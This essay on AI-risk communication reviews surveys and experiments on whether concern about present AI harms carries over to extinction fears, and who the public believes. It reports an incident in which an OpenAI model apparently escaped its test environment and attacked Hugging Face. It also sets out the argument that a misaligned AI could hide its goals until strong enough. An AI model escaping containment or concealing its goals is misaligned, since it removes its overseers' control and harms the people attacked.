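The best figure for how long concern about AI lasts is still from Alexander's blog, where about two thirds of the increase remained after a month, but he had not chosen those essays to frighten anyone. Nobody appears to have measured how long fear of AI lasts after a frightening message. Roniger's participants told her what they intended to do over the following six months, but she had only a summer to finish her dissertation, so she couldn't find out whether they did it.

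## Whether concern about present harms extends to catastrophe

Warnings about extinction can raise people's sense of danger, but some campaigners prefer to start with jobs and children because they expect a bigger response. Even if they are right, their plan also requires this concern to spread to catastrophic risks. Such a transfer would occur if someone read an article saying that AI may take their job and then became more worried that AI could escape human control, which the article never mentioned. Researchers have compared the appeal of different harms several times, but they have hardly studied transfer.

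### Eighteen messages in competition

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers had written 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They recruited respondents from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and presidential vote.

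Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, repeating this 15 times with different sets. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from giving every message a high mark. That is a real danger with this subject, since participants in the AI Impacts poll rated a claim about music the third-best argument for extinction risk.

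Each person saw 60 messages in total (15 × 4), so the whole sample saw each of the 18 about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people picked a message about jobs as most compelling 1,225 times and least compelling 525 times. It would score (1,225 − 525) ÷ 3,500 = +0.20. A message about extinction picked as most compelling 630 times and least compelling 1,330 times would score −0.20. A score of zero means that people picked a message as most and least compelling equally often.

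Jobs came first in the actual results and extinction came last. The three messages about children also did very well, all about equally. The paper's abstract calls extinction the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people tended to pick messages about inequality and mental health as the least compelling, so the results don't divide neatly into present harms and catastrophes. Perhaps it matters more that a danger is easy to picture than that it is happening now. The wording of individual messages also mattered. Much of the poor score for mental health came from one message, in which a user recalls an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore". The other two messages on that theme averaged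 zero.

### What last place means

Every MaxDiff question has one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero. One of the six themes would have come last even if all of them had moved everybody. Suppose two voters, Ana and Beth, could rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each of four messages moves them.

| | Jobs | Children | Weapons | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
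| Beth | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Ana and Beth would both pick jobs as the most compelling message and extinction as the least, so MaxDiff could not tell them apart. Yet the extinction message moves Ana more than twice as much as the jobs message moves Beth. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go further than their test allows when they conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". To support that conclusion, they would have needed a comparison group that read nothing. Roniger's experiment had one, and her frightening article about AI catastrophe raised both perceived risk and support for a pause.

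The test also doesn't establish that messages about jobs lead to action, because respondents predicted what would make them act and the test didn't measure whether they did. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal from the British research group Social Change Lab, describes experiments that would measure both what people intend to do and whether they sign a petition or join a group.

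A technology founder's post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports the lab's March 2026 trial, which randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which fits Sandman's emphasis on outrage better than it fits a campaign built on fear.

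Extinction came last again, in a different country and with a stronger design. But jobs, which ranked first among the six themes tested in America, finished far behind the environment, which was not one of those six. Britons and Americans may differ, and the lab measured something else, but a theme can also rank first simply because no stronger theme was tested. The index also sets the top theme at 100, so we can't tell from it how many people extinction moved.

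Trippenbach and colleagues had a stake in their result. Two of the four authors, including the lead, work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI. Before reporting the test, they argue that campaigns should start with familiar harms. They share MIRI's fear of catastrophe and had no reason to want people to reject the argument for it, but they were already committed to a different way of campaigning, so they may have unintentionally written weaker messages about extinction. An easy remedy would be to repeat the test and let MIRI write those three messages.

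### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Many critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the damage AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real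 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants in the February experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, present harms and benefits. That wording mixed what AI *could* do with what it *would* do, so the later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected the answers.

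| Judgement | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
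| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values upward to allow for the number of tests.

On the five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised belief that AI can cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used them. They did not reliably lower any judgement about present harms. The only result that looks like distraction came in May, when readers of the extinction headlines thought that present harms would matter less (−0.42). That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and in June the change was slightly positive. The June figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent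 with at most a small distraction effect.

People in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd when one of them threatens humanity, so many probably used the scale loosely. The University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. However, the main questions asked what people thought AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter, rather than how worried they were. Someone could think biased decisions more likely than extinction without worrying about either.

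The experiments show that the charge of distraction is wrong about public opinion, but they can't settle it for politics, where attention is scarce. A survey respondent can be concerned about every risk at once, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between biased hiring software and loss of control.

### Why the result does not reverse

In the post on mobilization, the founder welcomes this finding and later argues that "all of the concerns stack". That would help a campaign that begins with jobs, but Hoes and Gilardi found only that extinction headlines do not reduce concern about present harms. Whether headlines about present harms raise concern about extinction is a separate question, and there is reason to expect a different answer. Someone who believes that an AI could defeat every army has reason to believe it could also do an accountant's job, but learning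 that software will take her job does not show an accountant that it could defeat an army.

The February figures are consistent with the easy direction, from catastrophe to present harms. The extinction headlines raised belief in catastrophe by 0.28 and belief that AI can cause present harms by 0.18, nearly two thirds as much. In June, the increase for present harms was about half the increase for catastrophe, but it could have been due to chance.

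Hoes and Gilardi also have data on the harder question of whether reading about present harms makes people worry more about catastrophe. One of their groups read only about immediate harms and then judged whether AI could cause a catastrophe. They plot this group's ratings but don't report how much the headlines changed them, because they were studying whether talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect in an afternoon. That estimate would be based on only five headlines from 2024, before much of the news that has made loss of control easier to imagine, but it would still be better than any other published evidence on this question.

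Whether concern carries over to catastrophe may also depend on which harm people read about. A story about lost jobs supports step 1 of the extinction argument, that AI will outperform people at most intellectual work. A story about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself, against its makers' wishes, supports step 2, that developers cannot reliably control what they have trained. A story about a data centre that drains the local water supply supports neither step. A campaign about water could create many determined opponents of AI companies without persuading any of them that AI might take over. If the British results hold up, water use is the harm that best moves people to act, but it is one of the least useful for persuading them of the extinction argument.

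Campaigners might settle for support for regulation, and some evidence suggests that concern about a familiar harm can produce it. In an online experiment, the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. But people alarmed about AI's electricity use probably want rules about electricity, so the result is little evidence of whether they would support a limit on training more capable systems.

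Some campaigns about present harms could make the extinction argument harder to accept. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems, wants the public to see AI as something people build and control. Its *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) calls the idea of AI as "an autonomous force that threatens humanity" unproductive because it hides who makes the decisions. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the best two of several definitions the institute tested helped participants understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them think of it less as sentient or conscious. Although the extinction argument does not require a conscious machine, someone who has learned to think of AI as a pattern detector controlled by a company may find it harder to believe that it would resist being switched off.

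### Worries that go together

People who are concerned about one danger from AI are usually concerned about the others. In the Rethink Priorities survey of early 2025, even people who agreed that harms such as biased algorithms deserve attention ahead of speculative dangers were more likely to believe that AI poses a significant danger to humanity. Half of the people who rated the statements saw a version that mentioned such harms without comparing them to speculative dangers. Their average agreement was higher (1.4 instead of 1.0 on a scale from −3 to +3) and more strongly correlated with that belief. Jamie Elsey, who wrote the report, suspects that the public tends to be concerned about AI in general. Advocates are more specialised and sometimes disparage one another's causes.

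In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. of the website Clearer Thinking describes a smaller survey that found the same pattern across more topics. In October 2025, he asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems, including scams, lost jobs, armed drones, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.48. Someone one standard deviation more concerned than average about one problem would therefore typically be about half a standard deviation more concerned than average about another.

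It is tempting to conclude that a campaign that raises concern about jobs will pull concern about extinction up with it. A simple model shows why it might not. Suppose that everyone's answers are made up as follows:

concern about jobs = general distrust of AI + feelings about jobs

concern about extinction = general distrust of AI + feelings about extinction

If the three ingredients vary equally from person to person and are unrelated to one another, the two concerns will have a correlation of 0.5, almost exactly what Travis M. found. A campaign that raised everyone's concern about jobs alone by one point would leave concern about extinction unchanged, while a campaign that raised general distrust by a point would raise both. A survey taken beforehand would look the same in either case, so a campaigner couldn't use it to predict which result to expect.

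Some of the correlation may not reflect distrust, because some people give high answers to every item on a list. All 16 of Travis M.'s questions were about problems, so we can't tell from his survey who does this and who is truly concerned about everything. This is less of a problem for Rethink Priorities, because people who agreed with its warnings tended to disagree with speeding up AI development.

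If general distrust of AI connects these concerns, much depends on whom people distrust. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues held, people worried about their jobs connected AI with a wider loss of control. That sounds like the extinction argument, but the participant from Illinois whom they quote was complaining that "the tech bros" see only money. In that account, the rich have taken control from everyone else and still control the machines. This kind of distrust might lead someone worried about jobs to support independent testing of AI companies' products, but it would not give her a reason to accept that the systems could develop goals of their own.

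Polling trends offer a rough check on whether concern spreads from one risk to another. If it spread easily, concern about extinction should have grown as concern about jobs did. In November 2025 the same researchers wrote that certain polls showed growing worry about some specific harms, including job loss, but that they saw no strong evidence of growing concern about extinction. Some later polls do show a rise in concern about extinction, though the September 2026 warnings about extinction could explain it on their own.

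Their search data are slight evidence that concern about present harms can extend to extinction. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in August 2025, and the researchers attribute the rise to news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. They treat it as incidental and use it to show how little interest extinction attracts by itself. Yet if they are right about the cause, stories about a present harm led some people to look up extinction, which is the effect their strategy depends on. But the paper dates the rise to mid-August and the suicide stories to late August, so it is unclear which came first.

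### An experiment on transfer

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to read only about a present harm and then reported the effect on their concern about extinction or their support for limits on the most advanced AI. Social Change Lab's trial came close, but the published account covers only willingness to act and a petition for AI regulation in general. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups that summer responded well to a message that moved from present problems to future ones, but focus groups cannot isolate the effect of opening with present problems.

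Trippenbach and colleagues do not expect concern about present harms to extend to catastrophe by itself, so a fair experiment should test an article about jobs both alone and as preparation for an argument about losing control of AI. Each participant would read two short texts. The first would be about AI and jobs or something unrelated, such as the history of typewriters. The second would be about losing control of AI or something unrelated. These invented results show average concern about extinction after reading both texts, on a scale from 1 to 10.

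| First text | Second text unrelated | Second text on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Jobs | 4.1 | 5.1 |

In this example, the article about jobs raises concern about extinction by only 0.1 on its own. The argument about loss of control adds 0.6 when people read it after the unrelated text and 1.0 after the article about jobs. Starting with jobs would be worthwhile, but only for campaigners who go on to mention extinction. If the bottom right figure were 4.7, the article about jobs would add only its own 0.1, and MIRI could reasonably say that campaigners should skip it.

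Besides measuring concern, researchers would need to ask whether people accept each step of the argument, since general gloom could raise concern without persuading anyone. A question about pandemics would help detect such gloom, because an article about AI and jobs gives readers no reason to fear a virus. Researchers should also ask whether participants support retraining for displaced workers and a ban on training more powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe, with a separate question for each policy. If only support for retraining rises, the campaign has won support for a policy that does almost nothing about extinction. A second survey a month later could ask how often participants had worried about AI in daily life.

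The study would have to be large. Fear appeals on other subjects move people by about 0.29 standard deviations, and perhaps a third of such an effect, or 0.1, would transfer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people per group

To find out whether the article about jobs changes the effect of the second text, researchers have to compare two differences, which doubles the number of people they need to about 3,140 per group, or roughly 12,500 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost that many, 10,800. Researchers would need to recruit more people to allow for dropout before the survey a month later. Over a third of the readers who took Scott Alexander's first survey didn't take his second, and at that rate researchers would have to start with nearly 20,000.

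An easier first step would be to reanalyze existing data. Travis M. presented his 16 problems in a random order, so some people rated superintelligence before they had read about scams and lost jobs, and others rated it afterwards. If present harms prepare people to take the larger danger seriously, the second group should be more concerned about superintelligence. With only 403 participants, the comparison would probably miss an effect much smaller than 0.3 standard deviations.

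## Whose warning is believed, and what makes the danger plausible

A campaigner who wants people to take catastrophe seriously can quote somebody who expects it, or describe something an AI system has already done. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested both approaches on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they reacted to each passage. The message began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to future catastrophes, and ended with six proposed rules.

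In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, full details emerged of how an OpenAI model had left its test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like conjecture in July, but many listeners now found it plausible. The firm had expected that starting with familiar problems would build enough trust for people to take catastrophe seriously, and had not foreseen that the script would also need a real case.

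This evidence is suggestive but weak. Engagious published neither its dial scores nor the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts. The scripts also made different claims about AI's effects. The first said that AI is making people dumber, which did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them. The second said that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. The second script's stronger opening may have made the audience more receptive to everything after it. A proper test would change only the passage about the executives.

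The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and listeners named films and television shows in response, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that such associations lead people to dismiss the subject as a supervillain story, but these listeners still took the danger more seriously. Perhaps resembling a film weakens a warning only until something like the film happens. After a real incident, the film may provide the mental picture that the extinction argument otherwise lacks.

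### Rules that people support without the fear

In the first round, participants backed the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules would have the Department of Energy test AI systems, and would make companies report worrying incidents and build in a "kill switch". They would also tighten export controls on chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

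Support for these six rules doesn't show that campaigners needn't make catastrophe plausible, because a person can want every one of them for ordinary reasons. Someone who dislikes the data centre down the road wants a say over it, and someone who worries about China wants the export controls. None of the six would stop companies from building superintelligence. The worldwide halt MIRI demands would require people to give up far more, and it is hard to see why anyone would accept that without believing in the danger. Participants also only had to react to proposals they were shown, which is much easier than choosing a candidate because of those proposals.

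Conservatives and liberals had different reservations about regulation. Conservatives accepted it grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they mistrust bureaucracy. Some of the men worried that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In Witte's terms, these are doubts about efficacy, which a more frightening script would not settle.

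### Taking someone's word for it

A listener who accepts a warning because of who gave it is relying on testimony. The less likely she thinks the speaker would have been to give the same warning if it were false, the more it should persuade her.

Suppose two listeners each think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. One trusts AI executives, and the other suspects that they would talk up the danger whether or not it was real. The numbers below are invented.

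| | Executives' warning, trusting listener | Executives' warning, suspicious listener | A real incident, either listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing this if AI is very hard to control | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of hearing this if it is not | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Belief afterwards | 25% | 11% | 31% |

The first figure in the bottom row is (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), and the others are calculated the same way. The suspicious listener hardly changes her estimate, which is reasonable. If executives would warn about AI whatever the truth, their warning gives her almost no evidence. An incident can change both listeners' estimates because neither expects a model to attack a company if its makers can easily control it. This would explain the pattern in the focus groups and why expert opinion did poorly when AI Impacts tested arguments for extinction risk.

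Kim made a similar distinction in an experiment on climate change in Miami. Readers were more accepting of demonstrative evidence, which shows how scientists reached a finding, than of testimonial evidence, which relies on the scientists' authority. Kim's analysis suggests this was mainly because readers felt freer to make up their own minds, whereas a phrase like "experts agree" can sound like an order. Kim recommends demonstrative evidence particularly for audiences that distrust scientists.

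That explanation is less certain than the result, because it relies on the kind of analysis Coppock and Green distrust. The experiment also varied whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the article. The label had no direct effect, but readers found articles credited to a person more believable, which helped those articles slightly.

Demonstration increased acceptance in Miami but not support for policy. Roughly the same thing happened in the focus groups, where the support existed before anyone mentioned Hugging Face. Two studies on different subjects with such different methods don't establish a rule, but they give reason to doubt that a convincing demonstration will increase support for policy.

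The Hugging Face story is not quite a demonstration in Kim's sense, however, because people still have to take somebody's word that it happened. It is stronger than an executive's forecast because it describes a past event with a named victim, which could contradict a false account, while nobody can yet contradict a forecast about 2035.

An incident also supports only part of the extinction argument. It is good evidence for step 2, that developers cannot reliably control what they train, but much weaker evidence for step 4, that an AI could defeat humanity. A sceptic can accept every detail of the incident and conclude only that OpenAI needs better security. Campaigners who rely on incidents also need more of them to happen. Under step 3, a system with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to act on them, so an audience that had learned to judge AI by its accidents would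 be reassured by a year without any, even though that would not show the systems were safe.

### When an expert sounds alarmed

In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when experts criticise AI. They showed 102 students in China fake screenshots of negative posts about AI on the social media site Weibo. Half the posts came from accounts that looked expert, such as those of scientists, company executives and people who recommend AI tools, and half came from popular accounts without such expertise. Half the posts were emotional and half were calmer. After each post, the students rated how useful and easy to use they thought AI was, and answered questions about their anxiety.

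Students rated AI as slightly more useful after an expert criticised it than after a non-expert did (4.77 compared with 4.58 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it as more useful after an emotional complaint than after a calm one (4.83 compared with 4.52). Liu and colleagues suggest that people who distrust experts react against what they say. A simpler possibility is that anyone who gets very upset about a technology implies that it is powerful. Serazio describes this effect when he argues that a warning can advertise AI whatever the speaker intends.

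The students could have been responding to something other than who wrote the posts. Each account had its own two posts, so the experts' posts may have differed from the others in content as well as author. Every student read something negative before rating AI, so the complaints could have lowered everyone's opinion, but by less when they came from experts. ChatGPT drafted the posts, which were short, general complaints, very different from an argument about extinction.

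The results on anxiety may matter more to campaigners. Emotional posts made students more anxious, and to about the same level whether experts or non-experts wrote them. Calm posts by experts left students less anxious than calm posts by non-experts. If that held for warnings about catastrophe, a calm expert would be the messenger least likely to worry people. Liu and colleagues did not ask how credible the posts were, so the experiment doesn't show whether a calm expert would also be the most believed. The closest they came to measuring belief was an item on their anxiety scale about whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal, but they combined it with questions about machine consciousness and general unease.

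### Why people keep warnings to themselves

Some warnings never reach the public because people who see a danger don't always mention it. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people hold back warnings about unlikely disasters.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never came. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their likelihood of speaking up at 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if the public would know their names. Those who would have to warn publicly were also much more worried about blame (4.12 compared with 2.90).

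The reluctance was stronger when the disaster was unlikely. Participants in another study imagined a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same (1 million and 990,000), but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Chinese participants were more willing to pay than Americans for both storms.

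Caviola and colleagues also recruited people who might have to decide whether to warn others. They asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine that they alone knew of a threat to their town's revenue and would reveal it in a newspaper article. The threat was either a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million or a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million. Officials had a stronger preference for anonymity when the loss was unlikely, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Similarly, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe harm from AI than about a likely but smaller one.

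Warning of a 5 percent chance of extinction is especially unrewarding, because the person who gives the warning will look foolish in the 19 cases out of 20 where extinction doesn't happen, and nobody will survive to admit she was right if it does.

### Expected blame and actual blame

These studies mostly measured the blame that people expect, though two of the ten examined blame itself. In one, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable when the disaster had not happened, even though the person who gave the warning could not have known that it wouldn't. So the fear of blame has some basis, at least among people who read about an imaginary case.

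In the other study, when a disaster failed to occur, people trusted a warner more, and blamed her less, if she had stated how likely she thought it was. The villagers in the fable of the boy who cried "5 percent chance of wolf", by contrast, ignored his number. The result supports the writers who advise speakers to stress their uncertainty, but the study covers only a single warning, not repeated warnings like the boy's.

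In practice, people who warn the public may be blamed for something other than a failed prediction. Jacob Coxon was attacked within two days of announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, years before anyone could have said that his prediction had failed. According to Marcus, critics spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at the company and portrayed him as a Democratic operative. Because they objected to who he was, stating a careful probability would not have protected him.

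If fear of blame silences cautious people more than confident ones, the public will get a distorted picture of expert opinion. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers put the risk at 2 percent and 20 put it at 50 percent, so that their average estimate is 11.6 percent. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second speak out, the public hears eight people say 2 percent and ten say 50 percent. The average of those estimates is about 29 percent, roughly two and a half times the average for all 100 researchers, even though everyone who spoke was honest. The bias could also run the other way, since a researcher who puts the risk at 50 percent may fear sounding mad.

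Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts give their estimates and evidence anonymously, with their field and type of employer listed. That would bring in people who now keep quiet, but it would also make their warnings less believable, because listeners can't tell whether an anonymous expert has risked anything by speaking.

In another of their studies, people were much more willing to give a warning after someone else had, because they would no longer take all the blame if they were wrong. Something like that seems to have happened in September.

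### Two warnings from inside the companies

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he moved to Anthropic in July 2026, two months before he resigned. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

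His account of the two companies was more specific than most of the headlines. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people had not really taken in what was at stake. At Anthropic they had, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

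Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably pursue what people intend) and was "not clearly on track to". TechSpot also reported that he thought current models pose little risk and was worried about systems that improve themselves.

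Hubinger's post had 37 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that Coxon's first post had 104 million views within a day. About as many people watched *The Day After*, though a view on X may be only half a second of scrolling. Within a week, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, told public radio listeners that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, published by Tom's Guide, a website better known for phone reviews, said that the week had left millions of people worried.

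As the story spread, reports presented the speakers as more authoritative. TechSpot calls Hubinger "an alignment science lead". Stanciuc's article describes him as a serving executive. Hopkins calls him Coxon's "safety chief" and "boss", and leaves out his view that current models pose little risk. Hopkins's newsletter therefore gave readers a more senior source and a simpler message than either speaker had.

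The two researchers also made several different claims, and working at an AI company qualifies someone to make only some of them.

| Claim | Made by | How much an insider could know |
|---|---|---|
| People who build AI believe that it could kill everyone | Both | A lot, from talking to colleagues |
| Some executives sound calmer in the press than in private | Coxon | A lot about those he had heard |
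| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | A lot, since it is his field |
| Anthropic keeps racing because it distrusts its rivals | Coxon | A fair amount, though he was there for only two months |
| The chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10 percent | Hubinger | A good deal about the technology, but there are no past cases to count |

Most of the news value was in the bottom row, where the testimony is weakest. The third claim is arguably the most useful to a voter, because it doesn't depend on a forecast and the company could rebut it by producing a plan.

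### Candour or marketing

Stanciuc read Hubinger's post as an account of the state of the work from the person responsible for it. She thought it exposed a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone. Hopkins was most struck that a colleague still inside the company had agreed. Both were responding to what the speakers stood to lose. Coxon gave up his job and left the industry, and Hubinger told tens of millions of people that his employer was not clearly on track to solve its central problem. People seldom say such things to benefit themselves, which makes the warnings easier to believe.

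In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a British group that had marched alongside PauseAI eight months earlier, Jones (2026) described such warnings as "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful. He complained that journalists repeated percentages for the risk of extinction without asking how it would happen or what the evidence was. That is a fair criticism of an interview that stops at the number. But many of his examples of failed predictions are other people's predictions on other subjects, such as Bill Gates on spam in 2004 and Elon Musk on Mars, so they are little evidence about Hubinger. Jones also listed loss of control among the fears that have not come to pass, a claim that needed at least a qualification after the Hugging Face incident.

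The science writer Philip Ball objects to the insiders' judgement more than their motives. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. There is good reason to suspect some bias, because people who think superintelligence is impossible rarely take jobs trying to build it. Agreement among those who do is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But they also know things that outsiders don't, including what unreleased systems can do, and they are worth listening to on that subject even though they might be wrong about extinction.

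Hovland's division of credibility into trustworthiness and expertness helps explain the disagreement. A resignation is strong evidence that the speaker is sincere, but it is no evidence that he is right. Coxon's denial that he was marketing anything addressed his honesty, so it could not satisfy Marcus, who doubted only the insiders' expertise, or Serazio.

The effect of the September warnings on public opinion is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened that month. YouGov found that by September, concern about AI ending humanity had risen sharply since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. Warnings from industry figures had also worked better on liberals in the focus groups. This could be because conservatives discounted the messengers, particularly if they had heard that Coxon was a Democratic operative. They could equally have been following a Republican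 president who appeared before the cameras with AI executives that month. We can't determine which explanation is right from polls that included questions about the risk but not about who had persuaded people.

### Whom people say they trust

Most American voters doubt that the leaders of AI companies will put society first when they make decisions, according to *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026). They could still believe a warning from one. A smoker might not trust a tobacco executive to run the health service, but would probably listen if the executive announced that his cigarettes were deadlier than he had thought. Distrust should weaken a warning most when people think the speaker gains from giving it, which is why the dispute about marketing matters so much for executives.

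The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Their answers included academic and non-profit researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and works with many such researchers, so it had reason to welcome these answers. When it asked who should determine how superhuman AI develops, AI companies still came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

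Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, reports that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, though fewer do than before the COVID-19 pandemic. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists as a whole on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists got the lowest overall rating, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences.

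This distrust may help someone who wants to warn the public, because a person who thinks that AI scientists are causing things they didn't intend already believes a mild version of step 2. She may distrust Hubinger but still be receptive to what he says. Views of AI scientists were also less political than views of climate scientists, so a warning about AI has some chance of reaching both parties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers similarly found that AI was not a polarised issue in late 2025, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

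A government agency would be a less stable messenger. AP-NORC (2026) found that 44 percent of adults trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount, but the party that trusted it more had switched in two years.

| At least moderate trust in information from federal agencies | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 41% |
| Republicans | 26% | 49% |

The presidency changed hands between 2024 and 2026, so the same official warning about AI would have started with a large advantage among Democrats in 2024 and a small one among Republicans in 2026. The partisan split in the focus groups may be just as temporary, since it depends on which politicians the AI companies are close to. Elected officials also have a problem when they give reasons, because only 10 percent of adults told AP-NORC that policymakers always or often base their decisions on facts.

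No published poll appears to have compared clergy with these groups as a source of guidance on AI. This matters because Trippenbach and colleagues think most people take their opinions from friends and respected figures in their communities, and few people know an AI researcher. A pastor has no technical expertise but usually has nothing to sell. A churchgoing conservative who was unmoved by Altman and Amodei might be more convinced by a pastor who simply described what happened at Hugging Face. A campaign could test this cheaply by recording different speakers saying the same words and showing each recording to a random share of the audience.
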